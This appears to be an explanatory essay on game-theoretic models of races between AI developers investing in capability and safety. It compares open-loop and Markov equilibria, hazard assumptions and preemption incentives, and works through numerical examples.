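# Open-Loop and Markov Equilibria in Races to Invest in AI Safety and Capability

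## Commitment, observation and strategy in a continuous-time race

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete over years. Throughout that time, they spend money on making their systems more capable, which raises profit but may also raise a danger that all the companies share, and on safety research, which lowers that danger. Economists study this kind of rivalry with differential games, which are models where players act continuously over time and their actions change the conditions they face later.

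The predictions of such a game depend on what each player can base its actions on. A developer might fix its spending years ahead and keep to the schedule. Or it might adjust its spending to the current state of the race, or to everything its rival has done so far. These assumptions can produce different races even when the developers, profits and dangers are the same. This has led to a long disagreement over whether watching a competitor speeds the race, weakens safety work or makes restraint possible.

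De Zeeuw's *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications* (2024) traces differential games to the early 1950s, when Rufus Isaacs worked on military problems in which one side's gain was the other's loss. Around 1969, Starr and Ho extended the theory to players whose interests partly coincide, and economists later applied it to oligopoly, resource extraction and pollution. AI developers resemble polluters in that they are rivals who would all suffer from the same disaster.

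### The race and its payoffs

At every instant, two developers each choose how much to invest in capability (k₁ and k₂) and in safety work (s₁ and s₂). Their capability stocks, A₁ and A₂, grow at the rates k₁ and k₂, while a stock of safety knowledge X, which both can use, grows at the rate s₁ + s₂. The three stocks together form the *state* of the race, meaning the quantities that matter for future payoffs at a given moment.

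Profit rises in a developer's own capability and falls in its rival's. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write developer 1's profit per unit of time as exp(αA₁ − βA₂), with α > β > 0. In their illustrations, α is 2 and β is 1, so one more unit of a developer's own capability multiplies its profit by about 7.4, one more unit of its rival's cuts it to about 37 percent, and one more unit for each multiplies both profits by about 2.7. Both developers would therefore gain from joint progress if progress were safe.

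Developer 1 wants to maximise

V₁ = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt − Λ(t)) {π(A₁, A₂) − c(k₁, s₁)} dt

Here π is profit, c is the cost of investing, and r is the discount rate, which makes later profit worth less. Λ(t) is the danger accumulated by date t, and e^(−Λ(t)) is the probability that no disaster has happened by then. Disaster ends both profit streams permanently. Fudenberg and Koh's model differs in leaving out the direct cost of development and letting safety improve at a steady rate on its own, so only danger could hold a developer back. They also assume that developers care about disaster only because they would lose profit, and note that restraint would be easier for developers who cared about the wider social loss.

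Λ(t) adds up the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes now, given that it has not struck yet. Suppose the hazard rate stays at 0.01 a month for a year. The accumulated hazard is then 0.12, the probability of survival is e^(−0.12), or about 0.887, and the probability of disaster is about 11 percent. This is slightly less than the 12 percent given by simple addition, because disaster can strike in a later month only if it has not struck before. Over ten years, the same hazard rate gives a probability of about 70 percent.

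A constant hazard also reduces the weight a developer gives the distant future, exactly as a higher discount rate would. With a discount rate of 0.01 a month and no hazard, a profit of 1 a month forever is worth 100 today. Adding a hazard of 0.01 a month reduces that value to 50. However, a developer can act to reduce the hazard but not its discount rate.

The source of the hazard matters as much as its size. *State hazard* is danger from having a capability in the world, and *step hazard* is danger from advancing to the next one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes state hazard, so if capability has outrun safety, the risk continues even while everyone pauses, until safety catches up. Fudenberg and Koh had assumed step hazard a month earlier in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). There, the danger comes from developing the technology and vanishes once all firms have stopped, as if there were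 an unknown threshold ahead that only the most advanced firm could cross.

Step hazard and state hazard differ in what happens during a pause. Suppose two developers advance for a year at a hazard of 0.01 a month and then stop for a year. Under step hazard, the probability of disaster stays at 11 percent during the pause. Under state hazard, with no progress in safety, it climbs to about 21 percent by the end of the second year. If only one developer stops, some danger remains in either case, because the rival's next advance is still dangerous under step hazard and everything already built is still dangerous under state hazard.

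### Three kinds of strategy and one unexpected lead

An *open-loop strategy* is an investment plan fixed at the start that depends only on time. Developer 1 chooses k₁(t) and s₁(t) for every future date, then follows them. The term comes from control engineering, where a loop is closed if measurements of the system feed back into its controls. A heating timer is open-loop because, unlike a thermostat, it follows its schedule whatever the temperature.

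A *Markov strategy*, also called a feedback strategy, is a rule that sets investment based on the current state, regardless of how that state was reached. Developer 1's capability investment is then a function k₁(A₁, A₂, X). Some versions also let the rule depend on the date, which makes sense when the game has a known end.

A *history-dependent strategy* is a rule that may respond to all past play. De Zeeuw gives the older names for the three types of strategy: open loop, closed loop without memory, and closed loop with memory.

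Suppose both developers expected to be level after a year, but in month twelve developer 2 turns out to be three months ahead. If developer 1 follows an open-loop plan, it still invests the amount listed for month thirteen, because the plan sets investment by date, regardless of who is ahead.

If developer 1 follows a Markov strategy, it chooses its investment based on the new state. It might spend more to catch up or less because it is now less likely to win the prize, depending on profits, costs and hazard. Either way, it responds identically to a three-month gap however the gap arose, and it returns to its old level of investment if the race returns to the old state.

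A history-dependent strategy lets developer 1 respond to how the lead came about. Suppose both developers had been following a slow schedule, and developer 1 observes that developer 2 has deviated from it. Developer 1 may then race at top speed forever, even if developer 2 later slows down and lets the gap close. Fudenberg and Koh construct such a punishment in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which both firms hold back until either deviates, and then both race forever. Two races in the same state would then proceed differently if a firm had deviated in only one of them, which Markov strategies rule out.

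Most of these models are deterministic apart from the disaster itself, so a developer cannot gain an unexpected lead through a lucky breakthrough. It can do so only by departing from the strategy that the other developer expects. The main equilibrium concepts differ on how that other developer would respond.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If play goes as expected, a player's plans for events that never occur do not affect its payoff, so a Nash equilibrium can include absurd plans for those events. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, so every threat is credible. If the strategies are also Markov, it is called a *Markov perfect equilibrium*. For the Markov case, *What Does a Dynamic Oligopoly Maximize?* (Rincón-Zapatero, 2024) defines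 a subgame as a pair consisting of a date and a state, and requires the strategies to be best replies to one another from every such pair, including those that are never reached in equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh require a Markov perfect equilibrium to survive deviations to strategies that depend on more of the past than Markov strategies do. They prove that this requirement rules out no equilibria, because some Markov strategy is always a best reply to a rival's Markov strategy. A developer can therefore benefit from conditioning on more of the past only if its rival does too. Strategies that jump from one speed to another need extra conventions, since they can leave the path of play undetermined.

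### Solving for a plan and solving for a rule

Someone who controls an economy alone can find the best course with either Pontryagin's maximum principle or Bellman's dynamic programming, and the two methods give the same answer where both apply. In a game, they usually give different answers. Economists normally use the maximum principle with rivals' actions written as functions of time, which gives the open-loop equilibrium. Dynamic programming, by construction, makes every action a function of the state, which gives a Markov perfect equilibrium. De Zeeuw points out that the maximum principle could handle state-dependent strategies too, so the answers differ because of the strategies, and the choice of method is mainly a matter of habit.

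For an open-loop equilibrium, developer 1 takes the time paths k₂(t) and s₂(t) as given and solves an ordinary planning problem against them. The central quantity is the *costate*, or shadow price, p: how much one extra unit of A₁ at date t would add to the value of the rest of the game. Developer 1 invests in capability up to the point where the cost of a little more equals p. In general form the costate obeys dp/dt − rp = −∂H/∂x, where x is the stock in question and H, the Hamiltonian, is the current payoff plus the change in each stock valued at its shadow price. With a state hazard that can end the game, the equation for developer 1's own capability becomes

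dp/dt = (r + λ)p − ∂π/∂A₁ + (∂λ/∂A₁)V₁

where λ is the hazard rate and V₁ is what the rest of the game is worth to developer 1 if disaster has not struck. The equation is easier to read as a sum over the future. An extra unit of capability is worth all the additional profit it will bring, less the additional danger it will cause multiplied by what developer 1 stands to lose, with later dates counting for less because of discounting and the chance of not getting there.

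For a Markov equilibrium, developer 1 needs the value of the game at every state, V₁(A₁, A₂, X), and not only along one path. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation pins that function down:

(r + λ)V₁ = max { π(A₁, A₂) − c(k₁, s₁) + (∂V₁/∂A₁)k₁ + (∂V₁/∂A₂)k₂(A₁, A₂, X) + (∂V₁/∂X)(s₁ + s₂(A₁, A₂, X)) }

with the maximum over k₁ and s₁. An investor would recognise it. On the left stands the return that an asset worth V₁ must earn to make up for waiting and for the risk of total loss; on the right stand the dividend and the capital gain as the three stocks move. (Under step hazard λ itself depends on how fast the developers advance, so the expected loss λV₁ moves inside the maximum, and developer 1 weighs it directly when it chooses k₁.)

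To compare the two methods, differentiate the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation with respect to A₁ and write p for ∂V₁/∂A₁. The result is the open-loop costate equation with two additions:

dp/dt = (r + λ)p − ∂π/∂A₁ + (∂λ/∂A₁)V₁ − (∂V₁/∂A₂)(∂k₂/∂A₁) − (∂V₁/∂X)(∂s₂/∂A₁)

The additional terms measure how developer 1's capability changes developer 2's later investment in capability and safety, and what that change is worth to developer 1. In an open-loop game, ∂k₂/∂A₁ and ∂s₂/∂A₁ are zero because developer 2's plan depends only on time.

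Their sign determines whether capability is worth more or less to developer 1 than the open-loop calculation suggests. A stronger rival normally hurts developer 1, so ∂V₁/∂A₂ is negative. If developer 2 speeds up when it sees developer 1 advance, capability is worth less, and developer 1 has a reason to invest less. If developer 2 is discouraged and slows down, capability is worth more. The added safety term has the opposite effect, because advancing is more attractive to developer 1 if developer 2 responds with more safety work. These reactions depend on the particular model, and different models of the AI race predict different ones.

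De Zeeuw's leading example, a pollution game, shows such a reaction. Each country gains from production and suffers from a shared stock of pollution. When countries follow linear Markov rules, they emit less as the stock rises, so each expects the others to offset part of what it adds. Each therefore emits more than it would under open-loop plans. For two countries and parameters chosen for easy arithmetic (β = 1, γ = 0.25, δ = 0.4 and r = 0.2 in de Zeeuw's notation), his formulas give a long-run stock of 0.97 if the countries cooperate, 1.62 in the open-loop equilibrium and 1.90 in the linear Markov equilibrium.

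For another class of games, *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* shows that the rival's expected response has the same effect on behaviour as a change in patience. If the strategies in a Markov perfect equilibrium are linear in the state, its investment paths are also an open-loop equilibrium of a game that is identical except for a constant added to the discount rate.

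Open-loop and closed-loop equilibria sometimes coincide. *A class of differential games* (Reinganum, 1980) identifies games in which this happens because the equilibrium rule depends only on time, even though players are free to use the state. One might also expect the two equilibria to be close when each player is too small for the others to bother responding to, and *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) investigates when that expectation holds. The many-player case is of little help in analysing a race between two developers.

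Markov equilibria are also harder to solve for than open-loop equilibria. An open-loop equilibrium requires solving a system of ordinary differential equations with conditions at both ends, because the starting stocks are known and the shadow prices must satisfy conditions at the finish. A Markov equilibrium requires solving a system of highly nonlinear partial differential equations, one for each player. Bressan (2011), in *Noncooperative Differential Games*, shows that when the state has more than one dimension this system is generically ill-posed, so small changes in the data can produce large changes in the solution. For this reason theorists have mostly studied feedback solutions with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The race above has three stocks, so modellers who want Markov results for it have to simplify somewhere, and readers should check where.

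### Being unable to see and being unable to turn back

Modellers use open-loop strategies to represent two different situations. Developer 1 may be willing to respond to developer 2's progress but unable to observe it, or it may observe everything but be unable to change course, perhaps because it has already signed contracts for several years of chips and electricity. The equations are the same in both cases, and writers do not always say which one they mean.

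A developer that lacks information about its rival will respond differently to an unexpected lead than one bound by contracts. Suppose a newspaper reveals in month twelve that developer 2 is three months ahead. If developer 1 had only lacked information, it will now reconsider its spending, but if it is bound by contracts, it will carry on as planned. Greater transparency would therefore change the race only in the first case.

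The assumption that developers observe nothing about their rivals is hard to justify when a rival's capability lowers a developer's own profit, because the developer could learn about its rival from its own accounts. Fudenberg and Koh avoid this problem in one version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by letting capability affect profit and risk only after deployment. An internal lead then doesn't affect anyone's revenue until the developer deploys its AI model.

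Commitment can influence a rival only if the rival knows about it. In the usual account, a first mover binds itself, and a second mover sees this and gives way. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) separates commitment from observation and finds that even slight noise in the second mover's observation eliminates the first mover's advantage. An open-loop equilibrium does not depend on this advantage, because both developers fix their plans at the same time, each takes the other's plan as given, and neither commits in order to deter the other. A company that announces an enormous data centre to drive out a competitor is playing a different game, where it matters how well the competitor can check the announcement.

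Commitment can also be partial. Reinganum and Stokey (1981), in *Oligopoly Extraction of a Nonrenewable Common Property Resource*, argued that any analysis of a noncooperative dynamic game must specify which strategies the players may use, and they emphasized the length of commitment in their subtitle, "The Importance of the Period of Commitment in Dynamic Games". An open-loop player commits for the whole game, and a Markov player commits for no more than an instant. A developer that fixes its budget for six months, then observes the state of the race and fixes the next budget, falls between the two. Real budgets and training runs probably look more like this than like either extreme.

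The length of the period need not be assumed, either. In Caruana and Einav's *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, players may change their minds as often as they like but pay a cost each time, and this cost gives them the power to commit. *Racing to Ruin* contains a one-sided version. It assumes that a firm that stops developing cannot restart, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would be too expensive, so stopping is a commitment and continuing is not. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can resume whenever it likes, so pausing does not commit it to anything.

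### Why an open-loop equilibrium can rest on an empty threat

Suppose both developers have chosen open-loop plans that are best replies to each other, and each can now observe everything the other does. Are these plans still an equilibrium?

An open-loop equilibrium remains a Nash equilibrium when the developers can observe each other and respond. Developer 2's plan depends only on the date, so developer 1 faces the same path of rival investment whether or not it watches. In a deterministic game, developer 1 can work out that whole path at the start, so no state-dependent rule can do better than its best plan. The same holds for developer 2. The argument fails if progress is partly random, because a developer would then want to respond to a chance breakthrough even if its rival never responded to anything. The disaster is also random, but it doesn't affect the argument because it ends the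 game, and until then the developers learn only that it has not happened.

An open-loop Nash equilibrium may not be subgame perfect. Rincón-Zapatero makes the standard complaint that such an equilibrium is in general not credible, since a player may want to abandon it partway through. A small example by Starr and Ho, which de Zeeuw works out in full, illustrates the problem. Two players each choose 0 or 1 at each of two stages and try to minimize their costs. Their first choices determine which of three states they face at the second stage. The table assumes that they then play the Nash equilibrium of that state.

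| First choices (player 1, player 2) | Costs at stage one | State reached | Equilibrium costs at stage two | Total costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 5 |
| 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 1 | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 2 | 0, 3 | 5, 3 |

The Markov perfect equilibrium comes from the last column. Both players would have lower costs with the choices 1, 0 (3 for player 1 and 2 for player 2) than with 0, 1 (4 each). But from 1, 0, player 1 would switch to 0 to reduce its cost from 3 to 2, and player 2 would then switch to 1 to reduce its cost from 5 to 4, which leaves them at 0, 1.

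With open-loop plans, the players can reach the better outcome. Player 1 plans to choose 1 at both stages, player 2 plans to choose 0 at both, and their total costs are 3 and 2 respectively. Player 1 no longer gains by opening with 0, because that would take the game to state 2, where player 2 would still choose 0 as planned. Player 1's second-stage cost would then be 2 instead of zero, for a total of 4.

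So player 2's planned choice of 0 in state 2 deters player 1 from deviating. But if the game reached state 2 and player 1 chose 1, player 2's cost would be 4 if it kept to its plan and 3 if it dropped it. A player who can see the state and is free to choose will drop the plan, and player 1 knows this. De Zeeuw also lists every Nash equilibrium of the version in which players see the state and may condition their choices on it. There are three, including the open-loop pair, as the general argument requires. Only one of the three is subgame perfect, and it gives each player a cost of 4.

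The open-loop plans are time consistent, which is a weaker property than perfection. If everyone follows them, the game reaches state 1, where the planned choices, 1 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, are the Nash equilibrium, so neither player has a reason to change course. Time consistency requires this only at the states the plans lead to, whereas perfection also requires it in states 2 and 3, where the plans fail. Open-loop plans are not always time consistent. When one player commits first and the other responds, the leader will generally want to revise its plan later, a discovery that changed how economists think about government promises.

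An open-loop equilibrium in the AI race might likewise depend on developer 2 continuing at full speed after developer 1 takes an unexpected lead, even though developer 2 would by then do better to slow down. Whether this is a flaw depends on why the plans are open-loop. If developer 2 has committed to its plan, it will continue, so the threat is credible. If it cannot observe the lead, it will also continue, because it doesn't know that anything has changed. The threat is empty only if developer 2 can both observe the lead and change its plan in response.

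## The view that plans fixed in advance predict the race

Open-loop analysis suits a race in which developers learn little about one another and cannot change course quickly. AI developers do much of their research in private, and one that finds a better training method has a strong reason to hide it. Competitors often see only the finished model, long after the decisions that produced it, so even a prompt reaction comes late.

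Long commitments, such as contracts for chips and electricity, strengthen the case for this view. *Dynamic Game Results of the Acquisition of New Technology* compares open-loop and closed-loop play between two firms that choose prices and capacity, and gives the example of a labour contract. A firm that has promised a union to keep its entire workforce must do so whatever its competitor does.

Open-loop games are also easier to solve. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) describes a family of models in which firms add capacity under uncertain demand. In the open-loop equilibria of these models, a firm can ignore all later investment, including its own, and consider only when one more unit would pay for itself. A better argument for open-loop models than convenience, which is a weak one, comes from a race in which firms can watch each other as closely as they like and still do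 exactly what they planned.

### Reinganum's innovation race

In *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982), n identical firms try to make the same discovery before a date T, when they give up. Firm i adds to its stock of knowledge zᵢ at a rate uᵢ, which costs it ½uᵢ² per unit of time. The probability that a firm has succeeded by the time its stock reaches z is 1 − e^(−θz), where θ measures how productive research is.

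The first firm to succeed receives a prize, the others may receive a smaller reward for imitating it, and all firms stop spending. The present value of each reward doesn't depend on when the discovery comes, so a firm's only reason to hurry is that another may succeed first.

A firm in this game can let its effort depend on the date and on every firm's stock of knowledge. The content of each firm's research stays private, whereas *Dynamic games of innovation* (Reinganum, 1981) treats research findings as a public good. If the winner takes everything and its prize has a present value of P, each firm's equilibrium effort is

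u*(t) = 2θ(n − 1)Pe^(rt) / (2n − 1 − exp{Pθ²(n − 1)(e^(rt) − e^(rT))/r})

provided that no physical limit on the speed of research gets in the way. The stocks of knowledge do not appear. Each firm could have written down its whole path of effort at the start.

For two firms, a prize of 1, θ = 0.5, a discount rate of 5 percent a year and a deadline after ten years, the formula gives an effort of 0.34 at the start, 0.45 after five years and 0.82 at the deadline, if neither firm has succeeded by then. A firm's chance of discovery per year, θu, rises from about 0.17 to 0.41.

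The reason for the rise is easier to see in another form of the same equation. Let W(t) be the present value of still being in the race at date t. Then

u*(t) = θe^(rt)(P − W(t))

A firm that succeeds gains the prize P but gives up its place in the race, worth W, so its net gain is P − W. As the deadline approaches, W falls to zero and the net gain grows. The factor e^(rt) appears because the prize keeps its present value while the present cost of research falls with time. Neither cause has much to do with rivalry. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski 2003) considers a version with no deadline and a prize that does not grow, in which effort is constant. Anyone who cites Reinganum's race to predict ever-increasing spending on AI therefore has to defend the deadline and the growing prize.

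In Reinganum's model, more rivals make each firm work harder when the winner takes everything. In the example above, the starting effort of 0.34 would approach 0.5 as the number of firms grew. Loury's earlier model predicts the opposite, and Reinganum traces the difference to costs. Loury's firms pay for their whole research programme at the outset, so a new rival lowers the expected prize without lowering the expected cost, whereas Reinganum's firms stop paying as soon as someone wins. Predictions from fixed plans therefore depend on how much spending a firm can still cancel.

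### Why the rival's knowledge drops out

Suppose that firm 2 has worked twice as hard as firm 1 for five years and has twice the knowledge, but neither has succeeded. If they now work equally hard, they are equally likely to win. With an exponential distribution, a firm that has not yet succeeded has a chance θu of succeeding per unit of time, however much it knows. Firm 2's extra work only raised its chance of succeeding during those five years.

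Firm 1 therefore has no use for information about firm 2's stock, or even about its own. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation reduces to

0 = W′(t) + max { θu(P − W) − ½e^(−rt)u² } − (n − 1)θu*W

with the maximum over u. Only the date is left. Since this holds whatever the firms did earlier, the open-loop equilibrium is also subgame perfect. Reinganum attributes the coincidence to the "memorylessness" of the exponential distribution and warns that it will not carry over to other distributions. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that such a contest is not really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead.

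The prize and the cost of research must also be independent of the stocks. In the AI race described earlier, profit depends directly on both developers' capability, so one might expect the coincidence to disappear. It can survive in a special case. Suppose that investment is free, that developer 1's profit is exp(αA₁ − βA₂), and that the hazard rate λ depends only on how fast each developer is advancing. If the race is worth v times current profit to developer 1, its equation becomes

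rv = max { 1 + v(αk₁ − βk₂ − λ(k₁, k₂)) }

and the capability stocks have dropped out again. A lead raises what developer 1 can gain by advancing and what it can lose in a disaster by the same proportion, so its best speed does not change. With λ = ½(k₁² + k₂²), for example, each developer advances at speed α forever, whoever is ahead.

The open-loop and Markov equilibria no longer coincide under a state hazard, because the danger then depends on how far capability is ahead of safety. They also differ when only the most advanced developer creates a step hazard, as in *Racing to Ruin*, because each developer then needs to know whether it is in the lead.

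### Many small players and a few large ones

Where the stocks do matter, open-loop and Markov equilibria may differ even if each player is too small to affect the others' payoffs. Fudenberg and Levine give an example of this with two stages and a continuum of players. Everyone can see what each individual did at the first stage, so players can respond to one player's move even though the move itself harms nobody.

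*When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies one large player facing many small players who are not anonymous. The small players lose their influence as their number grows if others observe their actions with noise and the large player has a limited number of actions.

With several rivals, the difference between the open-loop and Markov conditions for developer 1's capability includes a sum over all of them:

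Σⱼ (∂V₁/∂Aⱼ)(∂kⱼ/∂A₁)

Each rival's reaction may shrink as the number of rivals grows, but there are also more reactions to add up, and their total has to be negligible for the view to hold.

A frontier with only a few developers does not meet this condition. In the two-developer race, an advance by one developer greatly reduces the other's profit, and a competitor that could anticipate this and respond would be unlikely to ignore it. The many small firms that build products on frontier models come closer to meeting the condition, but they do not determine how fast the race moves.

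### When accumulated knowledge counts

The memoryless assumption is hard to believe of most research. A team that has worked on a problem for three years usually knows more about it than one that started last week, and is more likely to solve it this month. Doraszelski builds this into the race by making a firm's chance of discovery per unit of time

h = θu + γz^ψ

The first term is the contribution of current effort and the second that of accumulated knowledge, which can also fade as staff leave. Setting γ to zero gives back Reinganum's case. If γ is positive and the cost of effort is ½u², firm 1's best effort is

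u₁ = θ(P − V₁) + ∂V₁/∂z₁

where P is now the prize at the moment of discovery and V₁ is the value of the race to firm 1. Effort still brings a chance of immediate success, as it did for Reinganum, but it now also adds to a stock that will help later. Because a rival with more knowledge is more likely to win soon, V₁ depends on z₂ as well as z₁. Firm 1 now has a reason to watch its rival, and the open-loop and Markov equilibria no longer coincide.

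Doraszelski could not solve this game by hand, so he approximated its solutions by computer. He set the prize so that each race would last three years on average. If knowledge has constant or diminishing returns, the follower works harder than the leader, because the leader can rely on what it already knows. If knowledge has increasing returns, the follower may work less at first, but it starts to catch up once it has accumulated enough knowledge.

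Firms also respond to their rivals in ways that no open-loop plan allows. When current effort and past knowledge both help and knowledge has constant returns, a firm whose rival has a knowledge stock of 0.5 will spend more as that stock grows if its own knowledge stock is at least 0.31. A firm with a stock of 0.35 therefore speeds up even though it is behind. A stronger rival makes the race likely to end soon, so the firm can spend heavily without expecting to keep it up for long. Multiplying the prize by ten makes firms speed up as their rivals learn more, and dividing it by ten makes them slow down.

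Some evidence suggests that real competitors respond this way. After Celera Genomics challenged the Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster during 1999. Doraszelski also cites four empirical studies as evidence that lagging firms try to catch up, at least sometimes. This evidence doesn't show how common the pattern is, but a memoryless race cannot produce it.

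His simulations nevertheless partly support the open-loop view. They suggest that firms' reactions to each other matter less than the growth of their own knowledge, which lets them reduce their effort over time. A firm with a fixed plan can foresee how its knowledge will grow and schedule the same reduction. Its open-loop path could then be close to the Markov path, although the firm would do badly after a surprise such as Celera's challenge.

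### Plans that a watching firm would abandon

Models of when to invest raise a different difficulty for fixed plans. In *Option Exercise Games*, Grenadier (2002) studies competing firms that choose when to expand. The firms cannot undo an investment, so they can benefit from waiting to learn more about demand, and the right to wait has an *option value*. Competition makes waiting less attractive because a rival's expansion lowers the price every firm receives.

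*Preempting Preemptive Investment* (Novy-Marx 2009) gives formulas for how long firms wait to invest. Suppose that 1 percent more capacity lowers the price by half a percent, and that perfectly competitive firms would invest when the price reached 1. A monopolist would wait until the price reached 2, because new capacity reduces its earnings on existing capacity. Two equal firms with open-loop plans would invest at about 1.33, because each bears only half of that loss.

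Suppose the price is 1.2 and firm 1 expands early. Under the open-loop plan, firm 2's investment depends only on demand, so firm 2 will expand on schedule even if firm 1 has built so much that the investment loses money. Firm 1 expects this and has no reason to move early. But if firm 2 can see firm 1's capacity and change its plan, it will do better to hold back. Firm 1 then takes some of the growth firm 2 was waiting for, and firm 2 could do the same to firm 1 by expanding first.

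Back and Paulsen (2009) make this objection in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*. Grenadier's investment rules form an equilibrium in open-loop strategies, but not when firms can respond to each other's capital. Back and Paulsen find closed-loop strategies that are best replies to each other and lead to the perfectly competitive outcome, in which firms invest at a price of 1 and the option to wait is worth nothing. If AI developers behaved like this, an open-loop forecast would greatly overstate how long they would wait to invest.

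Novy-Marx constructs a Markov perfect equilibrium in which firms can see their rivals' capital and change their plans, yet invest the same amounts as under Grenadier's fixed plans. The smaller firm expands in time to stop the larger one from taking its future opportunities, so the larger firm gains nothing by moving early. The open-loop path can therefore be correct even if the firms would not follow open-loop rules after a deviation.

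But the same game has other Markov perfect equilibria. One is perfectly competitive, and in another the firms share monopoly profits because each would respond instantly to any extra investment by the other. Novy-Marx does not claim to know which equilibrium firms would play, and Steg, using a different equilibrium concept, also finds a range of outcomes. So the open-loop path could result when firms watch each other, but the reply gives little reason to expect it over the other outcomes.

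### How close a fixed plan can come

An inaccurate open-loop model can still be useful if the direction of its error is known. In games where linear Markov rules produce the path of an open-loop game with a different discount rate, the model is wrong only about how patient the players are. For a game of resource depletion, *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* concludes that the open-loop solution conserves more of the resource than the Markov solution. But the direction varies between games. In Reynolds's capacity game, firms build more than open-loop plans would suggest because their rivals will see the capacity and hold back.

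Fixed budgets give the open-loop view only limited support. Suppose each developer sets its spending for a year at a time. Anyone who knows the budgets can forecast this year's spending, but each developer chose its budget expecting the other to see the results and respond next year. An open-loop equilibrium leaves out that expectation. It is a good approximation if the commitment lasts for most of the time that the new capability will affect profit and danger, but one year is unlikely to be long enough.

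Secrecy is similarly limited, because it makes open-loop analysis exact only if it lasts until the end of the race, for example if rivals learn nothing about each other's progress before one of them makes the discovery that wins the whole prize. The *detection lag* is the time between a developer's action and its rival's learning of it. With discount and hazard rates of 0.01 a month each, a reaction six months late still counts for about 89 percent as much as an immediate one. The delay would have to reach almost three years to halve the reaction's weight.

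## The view that watching a rival speeds up capability investment

A developer that expects its rival to see its progress within months can try to influence what the rival does next. Suppose developer 2 invests less when it sees that developer 1 is ahead. Developer 1 then has a reason to invest early to discourage developer 2, even if the extra capability earns little by itself. Economists call this *preemption*. If both developers reason this way, both invest more than they would under plans fixed in advance, so watching each other speeds up the race.

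### From a head start to a lasting incentive

The argument comes from research on firms that build factories. Spence (1979), in *Investment Strategy and Growth in a New Market*, studied a growing market in which physical and financial limits restrict how fast firms can expand. A firm that enters early or grows quickly can use its lead to invest preemptively. Spence compared his analysis to Stackelberg's model of oligopoly, in which a leader chooses its output first and a follower responds.

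Suppose two firms build capacity at no cost and sell everything they can make, and firm i's profit is Kᵢ(300 − K₁ − K₂), where Kᵢ is its capacity. If the firms choose at the same time, each builds 100 and earns 10,000. If firm 1 goes first, it builds 150 and firm 2 responds with 75. Firm 1 earns 11,250 and firm 2 earns 5,625.

However, once firm 2 has settled on a capacity of 75, firm 1 would earn more with 112.5 than with 150. If firm 1 could reduce its capacity, firm 2 would expect it to do so and would build more. Firm 1's lead therefore deters firm 2 only because firm 1 cannot undo its investment. Fudenberg and Tirole (1983), in *Capital as a Commitment*, analyzed Spence's problem more rigorously by looking for Markov perfect equilibria, and found many. In some, both firms stop building early because each expects the other to resume building if it continues.

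Reynolds (1987), in *Capacity Investment, Preemption and Commitment in an Infinite Horizon Model*, showed that firms can preempt rivals even without a head start or irreversible investment. In his model, firms can reduce their capacity but pay a cost to change it. In the Markov perfect equilibrium, each firm invests less when its rival has more capacity, so each expands partly to discourage the other from investing. Firms that commit to investment paths in advance lack this incentive and end up with less capacity.

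A race of this linear-quadratic type shows how the incentive works. Let firm i earn Kᵢ(300 − K₁ − K₂) − ½kᵢ² per unit of time, where kᵢ is the rate at which its capacity grows, and let the discount rate be 0.1. (These numbers are illustrative and are not Reynolds's.) In the open-loop equilibrium, each firm stops growing at a capacity of 100, where another unit would add nothing to its profit. In the linear Markov equilibrium, firm 1 follows the rule

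k₁ = 182 − 1.25K₁ − 0.39K₂

and firm 2 follows the same rule with the subscripts exchanged. Each firm's capacity now settles at about 111, and its profit falls from 10,000 to about 8,700 per unit of time. At that point each firm's last unit of capacity lowers its own current profit by about 32. It keeps the unit anyway, because its rival would see any cut and expand.

Reynolds, in *Dynamic oligopoly with capacity adjustment costs*, found the same incentive with any number of firms. Information about rivals can also do harm when firms decide whether to enter a market. Chevalier-Roignant, Huchzermeier and Trigeorgis (2010), in *Market-Entry Sequencing under Uncertainty*, conclude that entry is socially inefficient when firms respond to each other's moves, which they do not do under open-loop play.

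### A market race in two rounds

The same logic fits into a made-up race that takes only a few lines of algebra. Each developer builds kᵢ units of capability in the first round and mᵢ in the second, for a total of Kᵢ = kᵢ + mᵢ. Its payoff is

Kᵢ(385 − K₁ − K₂) − ½kᵢ² − ½mᵢ²

If neither developer can see what the other has built, each in effect chooses its amounts for both rounds at the start. Each builds until the last unit costs as much as it earns, so kᵢ and mᵢ both equal 385 − 2Kᵢ − Kⱼ, where j is the rival. Each developer therefore builds 55 units in each round, 110 in total, and receives a payoff of 15,125.

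Now suppose each developer sees the other's first-round capability before choosing its second-round investment. Solving the second round gives

mᵢ = (770 − 5kᵢ − kⱼ)/8

so each unit that developer 1 builds in the first round reduces developer 2's second-round investment by an eighth of a unit. A whole unit less of rival capability would be worth K₁ to developer 1, so the deterrent effect of one early unit is worth K₁/8. In equilibrium this comes to 14, and each developer builds 14 units more in the first round than in the second: 63 and then 49. Total capability rises to 112 and each developer's payoff falls to 14,847.

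Total capability rises by less than 2 percent, but first-round capability rises by almost 15 percent, and capability built earlier is dangerous for longer. If the hazard in each round were proportional to the capability in existence, the accumulated hazard would be about 6 percent higher than in the unobserved race. Safety researchers would also have less time to prepare.

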